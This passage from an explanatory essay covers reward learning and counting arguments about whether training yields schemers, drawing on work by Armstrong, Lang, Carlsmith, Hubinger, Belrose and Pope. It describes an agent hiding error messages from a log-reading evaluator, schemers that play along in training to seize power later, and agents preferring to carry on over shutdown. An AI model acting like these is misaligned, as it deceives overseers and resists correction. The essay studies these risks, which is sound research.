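Unfortunately, some pairs that miss the point entirely are also very short. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate.

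| Planner | Reward | What a robot with this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she would take, 0 for others | Copies her, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she would take, 0 for others | Avoids whatever she would do |

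The three degenerate pairs are short because short programs can build them from any compatible pair, including the intended one. One program applies $p$ to $R$ to get $\pi$, and another turns $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these steps take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the intended pair. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language. It is small in a language where the steps are easy to write, but a contrived language could encode the intended pair as a single symbol.

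It follows that the intended pair can never be more than $2^c$ times as probable as a degenerate one, however much behaviour the learner sees. If $c$ were 20, the intended pair could still be about a million times as probable. The conclusion that simplicity fails therefore also requires the intended pair to be much longer than the degenerate ones.

A fourth rival is the pair $(-p, -R)$, where, for any planner $p$, $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies $p$. This pair produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, and its description is only slightly longer because it adds two minus signs. It describes an owner who hates clean mugs but acts as if they wanted them.

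Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair if its planner has to run the policy once for each action it compares, but a planner that can read the reward's code can run the policy just once and copy the answer. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

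Armstrong and Mindermann offer qualitative arguments that the intended pair is long, and call the result a conjecture. One argument is that biases are detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A planner that captures this has to specify the size of the effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about bias contain information that behaviour lacks. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions, and people describe even their own values differently when survey questions come in a different order.

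### Kokotajlo's reply and the bias function

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are short but sees no good argument that the intended pair is longer. The intended pair could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because human behaviour is enormously complex too. He calls this possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If it is true, the shortest program for $\pi$ works by applying $p$ to $R$. Each degenerate pair contains $\pi$, so the shortest way to write one would then be to write the intended pair and add a wrapper, which makes it slightly longer than the intended pair.

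Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and this split also has degenerate versions. The universe might have started as an empty void with a law that lists everything that happens, or with initial conditions that contain the whole list and a law that does nothing. These explanations are only slightly longer than the shortest one.

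Stuart Armstrong answered with what he calls the bias function,

$$b(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{p(R)}_R(s),$$

which is how much value the person loses, starting from state $s$, by planning as she does instead of perfectly. Anyone who has the pair can compute both $\pi$ and $b$, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both. Up to small terms,

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) + K(b \mid \pi),$$

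where $K(b \mid \pi)$ is the number of further bits it takes to state $b$ for someone who already has $\pi$. For the degenerate pairs, $b$ is trivial, since the indifferent and greedy planners lose nothing and the anti-greedy planner loses one point at every step. For the intended pair, $b$ records every bias in every situation.

Both sides can accept the inequality, but they disagree about the size of its last term. Armstrong thinks the term is large, since nobody has found a simple way to compute people's biases from their behaviour. Kokotajlo replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for $\pi$ already contains $p$ and $R$, and deriving $b$ from them takes almost no extra code.

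The failure to find a method is weak evidence, because a short description can be impossible to find in practice.

No algorithm can, in general, carry out the instruction "Find the shortest program for this policy and split it into a planner and a reward", even though the instruction itself is short. Variation in human judgement is a more serious problem, because if people in two cultures split the same behaviour differently, at most one of the splits can be the shortest.

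The sign-flipped pair is a problem even if Kokotajlo is right that every theory has a doubly negated twin and physics still works. A physicist makes predictions with the whole theory, so the two negations cancel. But a robot takes only $R$ from the pair, without $p$, so the negation of the reward remains. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the intended reward stays about 1,000 times as probable as its negative, and observing behaviour never changes that ratio.

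Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough, though for a different reason. He expects the shortest account of a person's behaviour to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

### What the learner has to assume

Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a small example of the missing information. A woman bids for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to her. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as sweet and dark chocolate as sour. She bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark, but adds €10 if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60 and subtracts €10 if the number was 0.

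She may prefer milk. Or she may prefer dark, but the word "sweet" raises her bids and "sour" lowers them. Or she may prefer dark and actually enjoy any chocolate more when it comes with a nicer description. In each case, the random number's effect on her bids may be a bias, or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. That makes six planner–reward pairs with identical bids, and choosing one takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't contain. A robot sent to buy her chocolate should get milk on the first reading and dark on the second, and on the third it should also consider how the chocolate is described on the label.

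An obvious test is to let her choose the number. She should pick 0 and pay less if she enjoys matching it, or pick her own valuation if she knows it biases her. But even if she picks her own valuation, a learner that treats her as fully rational can add a reward for doing that. This looks contrived to us because we already assume a lot about people, for instance that they want money and treat it as interchangeable.

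She could also tell the robot that the number threw her off. But speech is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner predicts her words as well as her bids, so the robot has to assume that such remarks tend to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative. They infer that people must share them, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a learner needs few normative assumptions and can learn a lot from a few labelled examples.

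Evidence about how the person reasons could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game with Bob. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to please him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. She calls either way, but her reasoning differs, so a learner that could observe it could distinguish the two motives. The learner would still need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

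### Evaluators who see only part of the state

Someone who reasons well but doesn't know what happened can still mislead a learner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare results and the learner infers a reward from their choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this method in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for the case where evaluators see only part of each result.

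Let $G(\vec s)$ be the return of a sequence of states, meaning its total discounted reward. The evaluator sees observations $\vec o$ and gives probability $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ to each sequence that might lie behind them. Her judgement is the return she expects,

$$(BG)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\,G(\vec s),$$

and she chooses between two results by the Boltzmann rule applied to these judgements. With unlimited comparisons, a learner that knows $B$ can work out $BG$ up to an added constant.

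The matrix $B$ is a linear map from returns over the full state to judgements. Its kernel is the set of all $G'$ for which $BG' = 0$, so adding any of them to $G$ changes none of her judgements. Only some functions of a sequence are possible returns, because a return must be a sum of discounted rewards for individual states. If $\Gamma$ is the map from rewards to returns, the undetermined part is

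$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ is the set of all possible returns. Potential shaping typically shifts every return by the same constant and so does no harm here, but two returns that differ by a member of this set can favour different policies.

Suppose the robot brings the owner one mug at a time, and she sees only whether it looks clean. At first the robot's world model has only two states, looks clean and looks dirty, and her comparisons settle which is better. Then the robot learns about germs. She believes that a clean-looking mug has a 0.8 probability of being germ-free. If a germ-free mug is worth 1 to her and a germy one 0, she values a clean-looking mug at 0.8. She would give it the same value if a germ-free mug were worth 0 and a germy one 4. A robot that adopted the second return would try to grow germs on clean-looking mugs.

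The robot learns about more things she can't see, such as traces of detergent or hairline cracks, but her judgements still give it only two numbers.

| Hidden yes-or-no facts | States | Undetermined dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2,046 |

The undetermined share of a reward over states and actions stayed constant when the demonstrator knew the full state. Here it approaches one.

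### When modelling her beliefs helps

Her beliefs can reveal how she values even things she never sees. Suppose she also rates mugs from the washing machine, which she believes are germ-free with probability 0.95. If a germ-free mug is worth $x$ and a germy one $y$, her two ratings are $0.8x + 0.2y$ and $0.95x + 0.05y$, which differ by $0.15(x - y)$. If she rates the machine-washed mugs 0.15 higher, a germ-free mug is worth 1 point more than a germy one, which is all the robot needs to know to choose between them. In general, modelling her beliefs removes the ambiguity when zero is the only possible return in the kernel of $B$.

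Lang and colleagues give examples of both outcomes, in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not it did so, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average of the values of the two cases. Her feedback is consistent with returns that put an arbitrarily high value on success with suppressed errors, and an agent with such a return would hide errors even though it models her beliefs correctly. In the other example, the log shows nothing whether the agent installs a package or skips the step. Here the ambiguity vanishes, because changes to the return that wouldn't affect her choices can't come from adding up rewards for individual states.

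Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evaluators in four versions of these tasks. An agent that treated the evaluator as seeing everything never learned the best policy, while one that modelled the evaluator's beliefs learned it in three versions. In one of those three, the theory leaves the return ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

The learner also has to know what she believes. When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in $B$ provably cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the bound on those errors loosens when her beliefs barely vary. Suppose the robot thinks she gives machine-washed mugs a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.95. It then expects her judgements to differ by $0.05(x - y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the values of a germ-free and a germy mug. Because her judgements actually differ by 0.15, it concludes that a germ-free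 mug is worth 3 points more than a germy one, three times the true figure.

Nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) formalises this idea. A set $\mathcal V$ contains the ways a human evaluator might value the features. One linear map, $\Lambda$, turns a valuation into returns over the full state, and another, $\mathcal E$, turns it into the evaluator's judgements. The returns that these judgements leave undetermined are $\Lambda(\ker \mathcal E \cap \mathcal V)$. Lang and Forré call the model complete if $\Lambda$ sends to zero everything in $\mathcal V$ that $\mathcal E$ sends to zero, in which case the feedback determines the return.

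If the robot knows that the owner cares only about germs and cracks, and values each independently of the other, it has two weights to learn whether its world model distinguishes four states or 2,048. The owner's judgements can determine both weights if she makes them under sufficiently different beliefs. The extra states add no ambiguity as long as the robot can tell which of them have germs and cracks. If it isn't sure what she cares about, it can add more features, but a broader model is at least as ambiguous as the true model it covers. Leaving germs off the list would also reduce the ambiguity, but it would exclude the intended reward.

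### When the model of the person is too narrow

A learner gives the intended reward no probability at all if, under its model of the person, nobody with that reward would act as she did. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour can be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a very mild mistake in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues, however, found in experiments that this error shrinks as the model of the person improves.

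For example, most methods assume that people discount exponentially, with the same discount factor at every step. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of, say, $1/(1+t)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$ followed by $30$ one step later, and going home has a reward of $0$. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so she buys. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home.

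An exponential discounter never changes her mind like this. Under the true reward, buying a membership and then going home is worth −1, while going straight home is worth 0, so no exponential discounter would choose the first on purpose. A learner that assumes perfect planning and exponential discounting therefore gives the true reward a likelihood of zero, and the posterior probability of that reward stays at zero.

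Adding noise only slows this down. Suppose the learner uses the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of a half. Under the true reward, it assigns probability 0.27 to her buying. If buying earned her 1 point instead of losing her 1, it would assign probability 0.73. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by 2.7, and ten in a row multiply them by about 22,000, which makes the learner confident that she enjoys buying gym memberships.

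If the learner also considers hyperbolic discounters who don't foresee their change of mind, the true reward becomes plausible again. With the same amount of noise, such a person buys with probability 0.73 and then goes home with probability 0.73. An exponential discounter who likes buying memberships has the same probabilities, so her visits to the gym don't show which explanation is right. Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with the right discount function generally can't infer enough from such a person's behaviour to identify the best policy for her. In this case, a robot that believed she liked buying memberships would buy her more, while one that believed she was a hyperbolic discounter would get her to exercise.

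## Does counting the rewards that fit show that the intended one is improbable?

Many reward functions often fit the same behaviour and feedback, and a richer world model can add more. AI safety researchers use the term "counting argument" for reasoning that turns the number of fitting rewards directly into a probability. For example, if a million rewards fit the data and the designer meant only one of them, the intended reward would have a one-in-a-million chance by this reasoning.

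People who make this counting argument mostly apply it to neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to improve its results, and the network may end up with a goal that nobody chose. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI may come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, and any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn.

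### Labelling states good or bad

Suppose the world model of the robot with the mug has three yes-or-no features: whether the mug looks clean, whether it is free of germs and whether it is in the cupboard. This gives eight states. For simplicity, a reward function here labels each state good or bad, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible reward functions. The designer intends the one that labels a state good exactly when the mug is free of germs.

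In training, the robot visits four of the eight states and learns their labels. It sees clean-looking mugs without germs and dirty-looking mugs with germs, each kind once on the table and once in the cupboard. The four labels are consistent with 16 of the 256 labellings. If all 256 were equally probable beforehand, those 16 are still equally probable, so the intended one has a probability of 1/16.

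Now add seven more features, such as cracks and traces of detergent. There are 1,024 states, and the same four labels leave 1,020 of them open. The probability of the intended labelling is $2^{-1020}$, or about one in $10^{307}$. With $k$ features and $m$ visited states, it is

$$2^{-(2^k - m)}.$$

The data multiply the probability of the intended labelling by 16 in both cases, but its prior probability is far lower in the richer model. So if the prior is uniform over labellings and only an exact match counts as intended, the probability shrinks extremely fast towards zero as the model grows richer.

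However, a robot with this prior never learns anything about a state it hasn't visited, because any given unvisited state is good in exactly half of the labellings that fit the data. The robot could visit 1,023 of the 1,024 states, find that germ-free mugs are good every time, and still give the last state a 50% chance of being good.

### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply a similar count to reinforcement learning. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action in each state it visited during training has the highest expected reward. This set resembles the feasible set of inverse reinforcement learning, but it concerns the agent's own behaviour and only in those states.

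Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a reward function uniformly at random from this set. They then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. The agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to such a state and staying there is worth ten times that state's reward, so shutting down can be best only if the shutdown state's reward is at least ten times as large. If we take any reward function in the set under which shutting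 down is best and swap the two states' rewards, carrying on becomes best. The swapped reward function is also in the set, because neither state came up in training.

If the agent can return to $n$ states in this way, each reward function that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that favour carrying on, and no two functions share a swapped version. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the set therefore favours carrying on. This minimum is 90% with nine such states and 99.9% with 999, so a model that divides the new situation more finely can bring the share closer to 100%.

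The result also requires that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high and that no training state is reachable from the new situation. The uniform draw is a stronger assumption than the proof needs, because it would be enough for each reward function and its swapped versions to be equally probable. But a learner that extends a rule from old situations to new ones wouldn't satisfy even this weaker condition. For example, if training had taught the agent to follow instructions, a reward for shutting down when told to might be far more probable than its swapped versions.

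### Counting schemers

The best-known counting argument is about agents that do well in training for ulterior reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, calls an agent a schemer if it plays along in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The argument goes like this:

1. To get high reward, an agent that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it has to want the coins, the reward itself or something that goes closely with them.
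2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So more of the possible agents that get high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats each possible agent as equally likely. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a man who much prefers Mexican food will probably go to a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which doesn't produce a specific probability. There seem to be many ways for an agent to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have some reason to think training avoids them, "the possibility should be getting substantive weight".

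He also points out that a huge ratio may mean little. If there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the candidates, a hundred steps could cancel the whole ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But a step can only do this if training favours one kind of agent over the other. When a schemer and an honest agent behave identically, they earn the same reward, so something else has to make the difference, such as the extra computation a schemer spends on working out what its trainers want.

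Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes a similar count. He assumes that training will eventually be so demanding that only models that fully understand what their designers want will do well. He then asks what could motivate such a model, using the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's analogy of a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he cares about obeying the Bible, and Blaise Pascal because he expects to be punished otherwise. Only one set of values makes a Christ. Several Luthers are possible, because there are several equivalent Bibles and ways of reading them. Vastly more Pascals are possible, because a Pascal can want anything. Hubinger uses this count as a first approximation to an argument about simplicity.

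Hubinger measures the problem in "bits underwater", where each bit doubles the odds against a good outcome. At ten bits, the odds are about a thousand to one against, and a modest change to training might be enough. At 10,000 bits, developers may have to rethink their whole approach to training. He thinks the number is unclear but expects it to be above zero.

In this argument, a richer world model adds states, but it can also let the learner understand its own training, and then the data may fail to rule out goals they would otherwise exclude. Suppose the robot wants dirty mugs. If it knows nothing about its training, it will act on that wish and training will correct it. If it understands that its trainers will change it, it has a reason to treat clean mugs as good until training is over. In the labelling example, if all 256 goals gave the robot a reason to match the trainers' labels during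 training, the four labels would rule out none of them, and the probability of the intended goal would stay at 1/256 instead of rising to 1/16.

### The parody about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply by parodying the counting argument. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on those inputs. So there are more ways to memorise than to generalise, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce memorisers.

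They count the possible functions for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions is $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$, which has about 430 million digits. The network trains on 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all of them right still has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

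Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can compute the bad functions, so this can't be explained by an inability to compute them. The experimenters rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks had near-perfect scores on the training examples and chance-level scores on new ones. They were often close, in the space of weights, to the good network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new examples.

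The evidence about network size is the most relevant to growing hypothesis spaces. A wider network can compute more functions, most of which do badly on new inputs, so if every function were equally likely, wider networks would generalise worse. In practice, with suitably scaled training settings, they usually generalise better and never worse. For neural networks at least, adding candidate functions doesn't have to make the good ones less probable.

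The parody clearly refutes the uniform prior over labellings. A robot with that prior memorises its four labels and guesses everywhere else, and networks do not behave like that. But the parody doesn't show that networks generalise in the way their designers intended. The CoinRun agent generalised well enough to reach the end of levels it had never seen, but it didn't go for the coin. Tests on new examples of the usual kind can't reveal an error like this, because in those examples the coin is still at the end.

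CoinRun offers some support to both sides. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the behaviour. An enormous number of strange goals would still have fitted the mix of episodes, but training produced the intended one. However, the designers had to know which two goals to distinguish.

Carlsmith accepts that his way of reasoning would once have given serious weight to the hypothesis that networks memorise, and he thinks this would have been reasonable before the evidence came in. He returns to the man choosing a restaurant, who now lives in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that the man went golfing, we can infer that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Carlsmith argues that anyone who uses the failed prediction of memorising as evidence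 against scheming has to name a bias in the training process that both explains why networks generalise and disfavours schemers. A bias towards simplicity is the obvious candidate, but people disagree about whether it favours schemers or honest agents.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thinks the parody fails because a proper count gives more weight to simpler specifications, and so would not have led anyone to expect memorising. He also thinks that an agent capable of scheming could do well in training whatever its goal, whereas CoinRun agents could not. If scheming were ruled out for other reasons, Byrnes would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

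### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Even with dice, it fails if we divide the outcomes by resting angle instead of by face, since a die almost never balances on a corner. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

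A well-known example is Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord.

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer if the second point is on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
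- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer if the point is in the half nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the midpoint is inside a circle with half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

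Each method spreads probability evenly over some set, and the question doesn't determine which method to use. Writers on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate has taken place, have made the same complaint about the phrase "a random goal".

The complaint applies to the mug too. The prior could be uniform over rules that mention at most one feature, instead of over labellings. With three features there are eight such rules: every state is good, no state is good, or a state is good exactly when one particular feature is present (three rules) or absent (three rules). Only "looks clean" and "free of germs" fit the four labels, so the intended rule has a probability of 1/2. With ten features there are 22 rules. If the seven new features never varied in training, the same two rules fit and the probability is still 1/2. If all seven always matched cleanliness in training, nine rules fit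 and the probability is 1/9. So with the same ten features and the same data, the intended rule has a probability of $2^{-1020}$ under a uniform prior over labellings and at least 1/9 under a uniform prior over these rules.

The second prior isn't neutral either. If the designer had wanted mugs that were both free of germs and in the cupboard, that prior would have given the intended rule a probability of zero.

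The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests limiting the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, we should assign equal probabilities only to the values of the first, and derive the second's probabilities from those. This might justify counting schemers if an AI had something like a separate slot for its goal, and that goal explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks work like that. They expect training to produce many habits tied to particular contexts, which people may then sum up as a goal. They also argue that keeping general planning machinery separate from any particular goal is inefficient, because the network has to store information that its current goal doesn't need.

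Even an explicit objective inside a system may not explain much of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that has a language model generate many surgical plans, then chooses the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The program's behaviour depends on both the plans generated and how the classifier scores them. If the program compared more and more plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to settle on one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than blackmailing the hospital's administrator.

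This objection matters less for a learner that explicitly infers a reward, because its designer built in a separate place for its goal. But the designer also chooses the prior, and no principle requires it to be uniform. For a trained network, the prior depends on how training behaves, and researchers have to find out what it is.

### Is every reasonable measure against the intended goal?

Defenders of counting arguments often agree that a plain count isn't enough. One defender, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, says that you always need a measure, or a rule for how much weight each possibility gets, and that you can then multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. He thinks that under every measure that seems reasonable and well defined, an AI ends up caring about something other than human values.

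His opponent in the exchange asks what counting adds once every possibility has a weight. He gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be very confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time.

A little algebra shows why he has a point. Let $N_I$ and $N_U$ be the numbers of intended and unintended rewards that fit the data equally well, and let $\bar p_I$ and $\bar p_U$ be their average prior probabilities. The posterior odds are

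$$\frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{N_I\,\bar p_I}{N_U\,\bar p_U}.$$

Prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the rivals' average probability $\bar p_U$ can't be more than $1/N_U$. With a million times as many rivals, that ceiling is a million times lower. However large $N_U$ becomes, the rivals' total probability $N_U\,\bar p_U$ never exceeds 1, and it could be tiny. The count shows that the intended reward is improbable only if we already know that it is not much more probable than a typical rival, as a uniform prior assumes.

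Defenders try to supply the missing premise with their claim about every reasonable measure. One reply is that this only replaces a count of rewards with a count of measures. To get from "almost every measure disfavours the intended goal" to "the true measure probably does too", we have to assign probabilities to the measures, and Bertrand's problem arises again. Defenders answer that some measure does describe how training works, even if we are unsure which one, and that it would have to contain a lot of specific information to make friendly goals likely.

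Training may well contain such information. One participant in the LessWrong debate compared goals with legs. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produced legs because they were useful. Whether an AI's training favours the intended goal in a similar way depends on what its developers reward and what data they use, and we can't determine whether it does by counting goals. The defenders are right, though, that someone who expects the intended goal should be able to say what in the training favours it over its rivals.

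### Without the uniform prior

Suppose the robot puts half of its prior on the 22 single-feature rules and, in case the world doesn't follow simple rules, spreads the other half evenly over all $2^{1024}$ labellings. After the same four labels, and with the other features constant in training, the intended rule and "looks clean" each have a probability of about 30%. The remaining 40% or so is spread over an enormous number of irregular labellings.

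Next the robot visits sixteen more states, in which looking clean and being free of germs still go together and no other feature matches the labels. Each new label rules out half of the remaining irregular labellings, and their total probability falls to about 0.001%. The intended rule and "looks clean" now have almost 50% each. More data of the same kind won't change that, but the label for a single clean-looking mug with germs would rule out one of the two.

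So the vast number of labellings hardly matters once the prior favours regular rules and the learner has a moderate amount of data. A few probable rivals that fit all the data, like the picture reward earlier, limit the intended reward's probability. Seven new features add rivals like these if they track cleanliness, but not if they never vary in training.

Dropping the uniform prior can also make the intended reward less probable. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values may involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a network may need fewer effective parameters for a shortcut that obeys them on most training inputs. A prior that favours fewer effective parameters would then favour the shortcut, even if it were the only unintended rule. If the designer in the kitchen had wanted germ-free mugs except on days when she had guests, a prior that favours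 single-feature rules would have given "looks clean" a higher probability than the rule she intended.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict an AI's motivations from two things, which they compare to the evidence and the prior in Bayes' rule. The first is how much a motivation leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The second is a collection of implicit priors, and the large number of schemers is only one of these. A preference for fast computation may count against schemers, who have to reason from a distant goal to good behaviour. The intended motivation may also be more likely because developers describe it so prominently to the AI. But if the reward signal is flawed, other motivations earn more reward than the intended one, so the evidence is against it as well as the numbers. One reader objects in a comment on the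 paper that counting arguments aren't valid unless they start from the prior that neural networks actually have.

Estimates of the danger differ widely, as one would expect when people have to guess that prior. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is rare, so their figure needs evidence that training disfavours schemers. They offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. Mallen and Shlegeris note that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes but does so in certain contexts, on behalf of animal welfare or its own long-run harmlessness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the chance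 that training leads to undesirable long-term goals ranges from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases (whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits equally well) and on where people deploy it.

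## Do acceptable variants of the intended reward multiply just as fast?

Counting arguments mostly compare one intended reward with all the alternatives, but few designers need one exact function. The owner who wants her mug free of germs probably doesn't mind if the robot's reward function also gives a tiny bonus for turning the handle to the left, and she has no view on how it would rate a mug at the bottom of a lake.

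One reply is that a richer world model adds acceptable variants of the intended reward as well as unacceptable rivals, so counting only the rivals is of little use. Suppose ten rewards fit the data and three of them are acceptable. If new distinctions split each reward into a hundred, there are 1,000 candidates, 300 of them acceptable. The number of unacceptable candidates has grown from 7 to 700, but if all candidates are equally likely, the acceptable ones together still have a probability of 30%.

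The rejoinder works if the probability of acceptable rewards relative to unacceptable ones stays the same as the hypothesis space grows. This depends on how the learner assigns probability to new hypotheses and on which of the new distinctions the designer cares about.

### Splitting old hypotheses and adding new ones

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive their rule of constant ratios from a model of choice in which a possibility specifies what each available action would lead to. Suppose the robot can wash or stow the mug, and each action may please or annoy the owner, which makes four possibilities. If the robot realises that either action may also leave her indifferent, there are nine possibilities, five of them new. This is an expansion. If it instead discovers a third action, such as rinsing, each of the original four splits in two, depending on how she would react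 to rinsing, which makes eight. This is a refinement.

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change the agent's choice between two bets that differ only on the old possibilities. Given the usual axioms of expected utility, they prove that an expansion must then reduce the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same factor. In a refinement, the probabilities of each old possibility's parts add up to its old probability. Bayesian statisticians treat a new model in the same way, and *Bayesian Double Descent* calls this "extending the conversation", a phrase from Dennis Lindley.

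Under this rule, a refinement doesn't change the probability of the intended set if every part of an acceptable reward is acceptable and every part of an unacceptable one is unacceptable, no matter how many parts there are. For example, if the robot splits the 0.5 on "clean mug" into two parts and the 0.5 on "empty table" into a million, each group of parts still totals 0.5.

Expansion is less predictable. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities get. They think this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't determine the prior either. Let $p$ be the probability of the intended set before the expansion, $\delta$ the probability that goes to the new hypotheses, and $q$ the share of $\delta$ that lands on acceptable ones. If the old ratios hold, the intended set afterwards has probability

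$$p' = (1-\delta)\,p + \delta q.$$

This is higher than before if $q$ is greater than $p$, and lower if $q$ is smaller. The same formula works for posterior probabilities if $\delta$ and $q$ are also posterior shares, so new hypotheses that the data rule out have no effect.

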